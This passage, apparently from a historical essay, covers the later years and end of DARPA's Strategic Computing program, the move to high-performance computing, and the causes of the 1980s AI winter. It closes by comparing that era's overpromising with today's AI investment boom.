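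Schwartz left in September 1989. His successor, Barry Boehm, came from the software side of the defense company TRW and had his own doubts about AI. Leaders of the field, including Feigenbaum, McCarthy and Roger Schank, visited him and convinced him that AI might not survive without DARPA, and he backed the restoration of its funding. The recovery was short. The National Research Council reports that DARPA's budget for basic AI and related computing research fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

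The Pilot's Associate suffered for a reason that had little to do with Schwartz. In 1986 a presidential commission recommended that DARPA build more prototypes for the armed services. Soon after a successful demonstration of the application in March 1988, DARPA ordered the air force to stop experimenting and produce something for an existing aircraft, using available computers. The engineers chose safer technology. The official verdict was success, but Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project, considered the final product a failure.

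### The Connection Machine changes its purpose

Schwartz wanted to take advantage of the momentum behind parallel computing. Stephen Squires, who managed DARPA's computer architecture program, had been paying universities and companies to try several designs. He gave each new design a little money at first, then more as the machine proved successful. He also preferred to change one component at a time, so that engineers could tell how each change affected performance.

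The Connection Machine, built by Thinking Machines Corporation, was one of his successes. It had about 65,000 simple processors and was originally meant for the symbolic work of AI, which manipulates facts and rules instead of quantities. By 1987 Squires saw that it and several other machines in the program could also do well at numerical calculation, and he encouraged their builders to adapt them. With DARPA money, Thinking Machines released a second model, the CM2, in April 1987. It was twice as fast, had much more memory and included hardware for floating-point arithmetic, which scientists use for very large and very small numbers. By 1988 it could sustain between two and ten billion floating-point operations a second on large problems.

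Parallel machines suit some problems much better than others. To forecast the weather, a program can divide the atmosphere into boxes and give each processor one box, so that thousands of processors work at once and exchange results with their neighbors. Reasoning from rules often has to be done one step at a time. For the frigate with the broken pump, the program cannot conclude that the ship is unable to sail until it has concluded that the ship needs repair, so a second processor would sit idle. Roland and Shiman write that most of AI's symbolic problems were like this. Squires spent some of his architecture money on software to make parallel machines more useful for these problems, but by their account he gave up during the budget cuts of 1986 and 1987 and came to pursue speed for its own sake.

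His new goal was a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second. In October 1987 he proposed a five-year program to build one, with funding rising from $30 million to $110 million a year. A year later he had worked out the design in more detail. The machine could reach a trillion operations a second with a million processors doing a million each, or a thousand doing a billion each. He judged the thousand-processor machine the least risky and planned several generations of computers to get there, each ten times as powerful as the one before. He had mostly scientific and engineering applications in mind, such as designing aircraft and modeling new materials. Roland and Shiman call the proposal Strategic Computing without AI.

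Most of this was under way before Schwartz took office, and he later said that the change had begun without him. The CM2 was already on sale. In April 1987 DARPA had asked for proposals for what Schwartz remembered as a software program, and Squires used the request to start a second generation of parallel hardware. In June, Amarel and officials from other agencies had briefed the White House on a national plan for trillion-operation computers that Amarel had written with Squires and a colleague.

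Schwartz also had little money to give. He moved funds from AI and the applications into software for parallel machines and access to them, but funding to develop the machines stayed at around $20 million a year. In August 1988, Squires estimated that his program needed $32 million. Funding to put finished machines in researchers' hands was to fall by half in 1989, to $5 million.

### A federal program replaces Strategic Computing

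The large sums came from outside the office. Scientists had been asking for better access to supercomputers since the early 1980s. In 1983 only three American universities had one, and some researchers went to Europe for computing time. Robert Cooper told a conference that year that conventional supercomputers had little use outside the national laboratories. Other agencies disagreed and began paying for supercomputer centers and for networks to reach them.

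In November 1987 the White House science office published a strategy that combined this demand with Squires's machines. Squires was executive secretary of the group that wrote it. The strategy proposed $1.74 billion of new money over five years for parallel computers, software, a national research network and training. It replaced AI with "grand challenges", difficult problems such as predicting the climate, designing drugs and controlling nuclear fusion. Roland and Shiman remark that Squires already had the machines and these problems were chosen to fit them. This describes Squires fairly, but the scientists at the supercomputer centers had wanted such calculations for years.

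Meanwhile Congress was asking what Strategic Computing had produced. Fields, who became DARPA's director in May 1989, wanted to keep the program separate and had Schwartz put Squires in charge of it. That spring Squires began writing the annual report, which turned into a plan for a second phase, from 1990 to 1995. The plan kept the pyramid and the time lines, added networking, and dropped much of the military tone. Machine intelligence no longer had its own level of the pyramid and was now one item under "software".

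DARPA never released the plan. It had stopped publishing annual reports on the program after 1988, and Fields did not mention Strategic Computing by name when he testified to Congress in March 1990. He was dismissed the next month, after using DARPA money to support an American electronics firm that Japanese investors were courting. President George H. W. Bush's advisers regarded this as the government picking winners in the market.

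The same advisers resisted the high-performance computing program. Senator Al Gore had held hearings and introduced the first bill in 1988. In January 1990 the agencies agreed to present the program as something the country's researchers needed and to say little about competition with Japan, the argument that had helped Cooper so much in 1983. The president's science adviser, Allan Bromley, finally won the White House over, and Bush signed the High Performance Computing Act on December 9, 1991. His 1992 budget asked for $638 million across the government. By then Strategic Computing had fallen below $100 million a year.

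DARPA had already split its computing office in June 1991, putting Boehm in charge of software and AI and Squires in charge of hardware. Kahn's plan had depended on faster computers making better AI possible, but separate offices now managed hardware and AI. Strategic Computing ended on June 30, 1993, with no announcement and no final account to Congress.

By then the successor program was in trouble too. In May 1993 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published *High Performance Computing*, its review of DARPA's work. DARPA had $275 million that year, the largest share of the $800 million federal effort, and aimed to increase useful computing power a thousandfold by 1996. The report concluded that DARPA would probably miss this goal unless it paid more attention to system software. The auditors thought DARPA had overemphasized hardware while the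 software for massively parallel machines was still too primitive to make them useful. Intel and Thinking Machines together held about two-thirds of the market, and the auditors confirmed that DARPA had made no major purchases of new machines from their rivals.

Intel reached a trillion operations a second in late 1996 with a machine of more than 7,000 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. But the auditors had written about useful computing power, and the speed record did not show whether ordinary users could program such machines.

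Squires lost his post in August 1993. A year later Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy.

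## What the history shows about overpromising

Congress gave Strategic Computing a billion dollars and never asked what the money had bought. In the book's conclusion, Roland treats this as a normal result of how agencies win money for ambitious research.

### Large promises and missing reviews

Roland argues that an agency that wants $1 billion in new money from Congress "has to promise a lot". Cooper promised three military machines. Kahn distrusted those promises, but Roland thinks the program would not have started without them.

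Nobody can schedule research the way engineers schedule construction. Apollo's engineers already had most of the parts they needed, or could see how to make them. When one part fell behind, NASA could put more money and people on it. Strategic Computing depended on parts that researchers had yet to invent, so nobody could plan in advance how to join them. Roland suggests that DARPA may fail at 85 percent of what it tries, and so has had a lot of practice at hiding the results. Officials "promise what they must and obfuscate when they fail", and large programs escape examination. He recommends that Congress require a post-mortem whenever it pays for a program on this scale.

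Roland judges that Strategic Computing probably spent its money as effectively as any government research program, and more effectively than most. But he admits that his history cannot supply the technical and managerial appraisal that such a program deserves, and without one he had little basis for ranking it against others.

*Computer technology* (2003), John Alic's review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Roland and Shiman never compared the program's funding with what DARPA and other agencies spent on similar work. Alic thought a policy reader would ask about that first. He considered it misleading to call the program a failure, but saw few ways to measure success when its aims were so varied. Civilian benefits looked small, since federal agencies and defense contractors had bought 90 percent of Thinking Machines' computers. But new military systems take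 15 or 20 years to reach the field, and the program had ended only ten years earlier.

Roland's advice to research managers also conflicts with his account of Congress. He concludes that at this level of research an agency should develop a broad range of capabilities and leave others to integrate them. Kahn proposed something close to that in 1982, and by Roland's account Congress would not have funded it.

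A compulsory review would make empty promises riskier, but it could also make managers timid if the reviewers only checked results against the original targets. Something like this happened with the land vehicle. Martin Marietta's engineers had to pass demonstrations by fixed dates, so they increasingly worked on what the next one required and neglected more general abilities. Another company, ADS, wrote an obstacle-avoidance program that worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a parking lot. Good reviewers would have to ask what the researchers had learned as well as which targets they had hit.

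The history of speech recognition suggests another remedy, agreeing on the tests in advance. According to the National Research Council, HARPY may have exceeded the goals of the 1970s speech program, but nobody had fully worked out how to test it, and researchers and DARPA managers argued over the result. When DARPA returned to speech in the 1980s, it agreed on evaluation methods with the researchers and held annual tests. Successful techniques then spread quickly between laboratories, although critics thought the tests narrowed the range of ideas. The speech researchers kept their funding, even though their targets were as ambitious as most in the plan.

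### The causes of the winter

The usual explanation of the AI winter is that researchers and companies promised too much and their backers lost faith. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, largely accepts this explanation. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), a column for Communications of the ACM, he blames "an exploding bubble of hype", though he also mentions budget cuts and the cost of maintaining expert systems.

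Haigh, however, argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s, because the research community grew steadily throughout that decade. If he is right, the evidence for the familiar pattern of big promises followed by a general collapse comes mainly from the 1980s. Machine translation collapsed in 1966, but it was only one branch of the field.

Some of the funding cuts had nothing to do with AI. At the end of 1985 Congress reduced the Pentagon's research budget, and DARPA lost $47.5 million, as Salisbury (2020) recounts in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*. Soon afterwards Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts to balance the federal budget within five years. The Pentagon took half of the first $11.7 billion in cuts. Reagan exempted personnel costs and the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile-defense program, so the Pentagon's other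 programs had to be cut more.

The budget of DARPA's computing office fell by almost a third, from $244.5 million to $169.4 million, before Schwartz arrived. Squires offered to consult for the missile-defense program in return for some of the lost money.

Those figures cover all of the office's computing research, and AI may have been affected less. The National Research Council's series, which counts all of Strategic Computing as AI, shows federal AI funding rising from $105.6 million in 1984 to $252 million in 1986, then much more slowly to $274 million in 1988. The timing suggests that the deficit cuts helped end the rapid growth of AI funding, but on this measure they did not reverse it.

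Interest in the field began to fall at about the same time. In *Between the Booms* (2024), Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999. Schwartz took office a year after the peak, so he cannot have started the decline, though his cuts probably deepened it.

The market for Lisp machines collapsed for another reason. These were expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp efficiently, sold for AI work by companies such as Symbolics and Texas Instruments. Senator (2026) explains in *Implications for AI Research* that they could not keep up with general-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo, which cost far less and had many more customers. DARPA had bought Lisp machines for its researchers just as the field was turning to these alternatives.

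In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, the independent writer Gwern Branwen describes later trying one of the old Lisp systems and being more impressed by its programming tools than by the AI of the period. This fits the view that Lisp machines lost to cheaper competitors, even if they were good products. Hype matters here mainly because it had helped create such a large market for them.

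Hype explains more about the companies that sold expert systems. Senator puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone, and the start-ups needed sales to match. Many customers wanted a finished system for their own business, but the start-ups were selling empty shells. The systems were also expensive to keep up to date. Haigh reports that by 1989 Digital employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few companies had a use for the technology that was profitable enough to justify that cost. Even a system that worked might save little time. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which is only a small part of a doctor's job.

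Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold, widely doubted ideas sold by start-ups with university connections. But relational databases became standard in business, and one of the start-ups selling them, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful companies. The comparison suggests that early excitement does little harm to a technology that customers can use and maintain. This somewhat weakens Haigh's own emphasis on hype, although hype helps explain why so many companies bought expert systems before discovering what they cost to run.

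The winter was also uneven. Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were hurt more, because grants were harder to get. Businesses kept automating work with rules but called it "business logic". In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

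In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004), a review for Times Higher Education, the British computer scientist Jonathan Bowen criticized the book for ignoring programs abroad, such as Britain's Alvey and Europe's Esprit. Neither depended on the US deficit or on Schwartz, so they would have made useful comparisons. If their work on expert systems had run into the same trouble, the technology would be a more likely cause than American politics.

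On the available evidence, overpromising explains the crash of the expert-system business better than it explains DARPA's cuts. The cuts began because of the deficit, and Schwartz continued them because he thought the field lacked ideas.

### Poor connection or immature technology

Roland concludes that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection". He counts at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long. Amarel planned to integrate the work across the whole office, but he spent much of his two years trying to recover lost money, and the plan never had a proper trial. Some insiders blamed the program's failure on the funding cuts. Even some successes owed little to coordination. Carnegie Mellon's third NavLab vehicle, for example, used a laptop from outside the program.

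But Roland also writes that the program "went where the technology allowed it to go". If so, better management could not have changed much. Branwen makes this point against the book's long account of managers and their quarrels. On this view, expert systems and autonomous vehicles failed because they did not work yet or needed more computing power than anyone had, much as Hero of Alexandria could build a steam engine in antiquity but the world was not ready for steam trains. Political interference and management turnover may have disrupted Strategic Computing, but its main AI goals were out of reach anyway.

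The program's results support Branwen. Speech, language, vision and expert systems all went through the same leadership changes and deficit cuts. Speech and language met or beat their targets, while vision and the generic expert system failed. Neither poor management at the top nor the cuts can easily explain that difference.

Alic points out one case in which bureaucracy did matter. The Pentagon had given another program a near-monopoly on silicon chip research, which Roland and Shiman seem not to have known. Most observers thought this was why DARPA put its chip money into gallium arsenide, which is faster than silicon and resists radiation. Officials may have chosen the material for poor reasons, but their reasons did not affect how well it worked. Gallium arsenide never replaced silicon, despite decades of commercial interest in finding something better.

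Bowen found the program's overall failure unsurprising, given how many unknowns had to turn out well. For example, if a plan needs five breakthroughs and each has a 70 percent chance, the chance of getting all five is about 17 percent, assuming they are independent. Kahn's pyramid had this weakness because each layer needed the ones below it.

Roland's conclusion is close to Branwen's. On the book's last page he writes that the components of a research program "want more than connection. They want invention." He finds it hard to see how Strategic Computing might have succeeded. By that point in the book, "want of connection" describes how the program failed, and the missing inventions explain why.

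### Scaling after 2002

Roland and Shiman wrote of the program's last years that "AI did not scale". Methods that worked on small problems broke down long before they reached the complexity that human intelligence can handle. Salisbury made the same claim in 2020 and added that more computing power had not solved the problem. This was true of expert systems, but it is wrong as a general statement about AI.

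The change came from neural networks with many layers, an approach now called deep learning. Developers give such a network examples instead of writing rules for it, and training adjusts the strength of its internal connections until its answers improve. As Branwen explains, these networks keep getting better with more data and computing power. Faster hardware helped expert systems much less because people still had to write the rules.

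Haigh writes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025) that the surprises in AI became mostly pleasant during the 2010s. DeepMind built a program that played the board game Go at the highest level, then made advances in protein folding that earned Nobel recognition in 2024. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, extended the approach to general knowledge. Senator describes them as another way of capturing knowledge, from the internet instead of from interviews with experts. This avoids the main bottleneck of the 1980s, but nobody has checked all of the knowledge, and people can hardly inspect it, whereas an expert system could list the rules behind its answer.

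Deep learning also weakens Amarel's objection to a general problem-solving mechanism. Branwen notes that the same kind of neural network can interpret a road scene or translate a sentence. Kahn was therefore right that much faster computers would help make machines intelligent, but his program relied on the wrong software, and it probably could not have succeeded even with the right software. Branwen cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who explained that they did not work at the time because computers were thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and some technical details of the networks were wrong.

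Strategic Computing did contribute to what followed. It showed that companies could build and sell computers with thousands of processors. Branwen also traces Waymo's driverless taxis back to DARPA's driverless car races in the 2000s, and those races back to the program's robot vehicles. A post-mortem in 1993 would have missed much of this, which is another difficulty with Roland's proposal.

### Comparisons with today's AI investment

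In *The AI History That Explains Fears of a Bubble* (2025), Bernard Koch and David Peterson use the 1980s as a warning about the money now going into AI. They recall that expert systems needed more and more rules as their tasks became complicated, until progress stopped and the grants dried up. They quote the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who said that calling expert systems a step toward real intelligence was like claiming that the first primate to climb a tree had taken a step toward the moon.

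Senator compares the expert systems boom with the large language model boom in the most detail. Both led researchers to crowd into one approach. The main American AI conference had two papers with large language models in their titles in 2023 and 264 in 2025. Both booms also relied on special hardware. Senator thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, as it did for expert systems, return slowly to realistic expectations, or prove justified and transform the world, as the internet did. Senator hopes for the slow return and urges researchers to be careful about their claims.

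There is good evidence that large promises still accompany large investments. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies from the 1950s to the present, collected 239 public promises with a target year. The companies and their leaders kept only about 10 percent of them on time. For self-driving cars, they kept 6 out of 95. The study describes optimistic timetables as a way to raise money, which is Roland's argument applied to private investors.

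But the same study found that missed promises seldom drove investors out of AI. Funding for computer vision companies fell by 67 percent and for office automation by 86 percent, yet total private investment in AI never halved for long, because investors moved their money to the next idea. This may be less reassuring now that AI takes 82.7 percent of American venture capital, since a general loss of confidence would leave investors with fewer promising areas of AI to move to.

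The two periods also differ in who pays for the technology and who uses it. Haigh describes the earlier field as mostly academic, reliant on government money and rarely used outside the laboratory, whereas today's is commercial, funded by investors and widely used by large technology companies. The $1 billion or so of 1985 is also far less than the more than $252 billion of corporate AI investment that Senator cites for 2024. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) is far more critical of the industry but also holds that no earlier AI bubble was like this one.

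Other booms may be better guides to the financial risk. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) covers about 200 booms that required a lot of physical construction. Three in four ended in a bust, and in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. Today's boom resembles the failed ones in its use of outside money, much of it debt, but unlike them it has not built capacity before there were customers to pay for it. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure brings in revenue equal to 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. However, revenue must grow by 64 percent a year to cover the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years.

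A record net 38 percent of fund managers told Bank of America in November 2026 that companies were overinvesting, according to Stringham (2026) in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* that economists at Cambridge and London Business School put the probability of an AI bubble at 97 percent as of September. They based this estimate on 170 years of articles in The Economist and acknowledge that financial journalists often warn of bubbles that never burst.

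A bubble in prices would not make AI another expert-system boom. Stringham compares AI to the internet in 1996, when investors overvalued some parts and undervalued others. In Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble* (2025), Andrew Odlyzko points to the British railway mania of the 1840s, when investors lost heavily but traffic kept growing. Many customers of expert systems, by contrast, found them too narrow and too costly to maintain. The 1980s would repeat only if today's users reached the same conclusion about AI, and the revenue figures do not suggest that they have.
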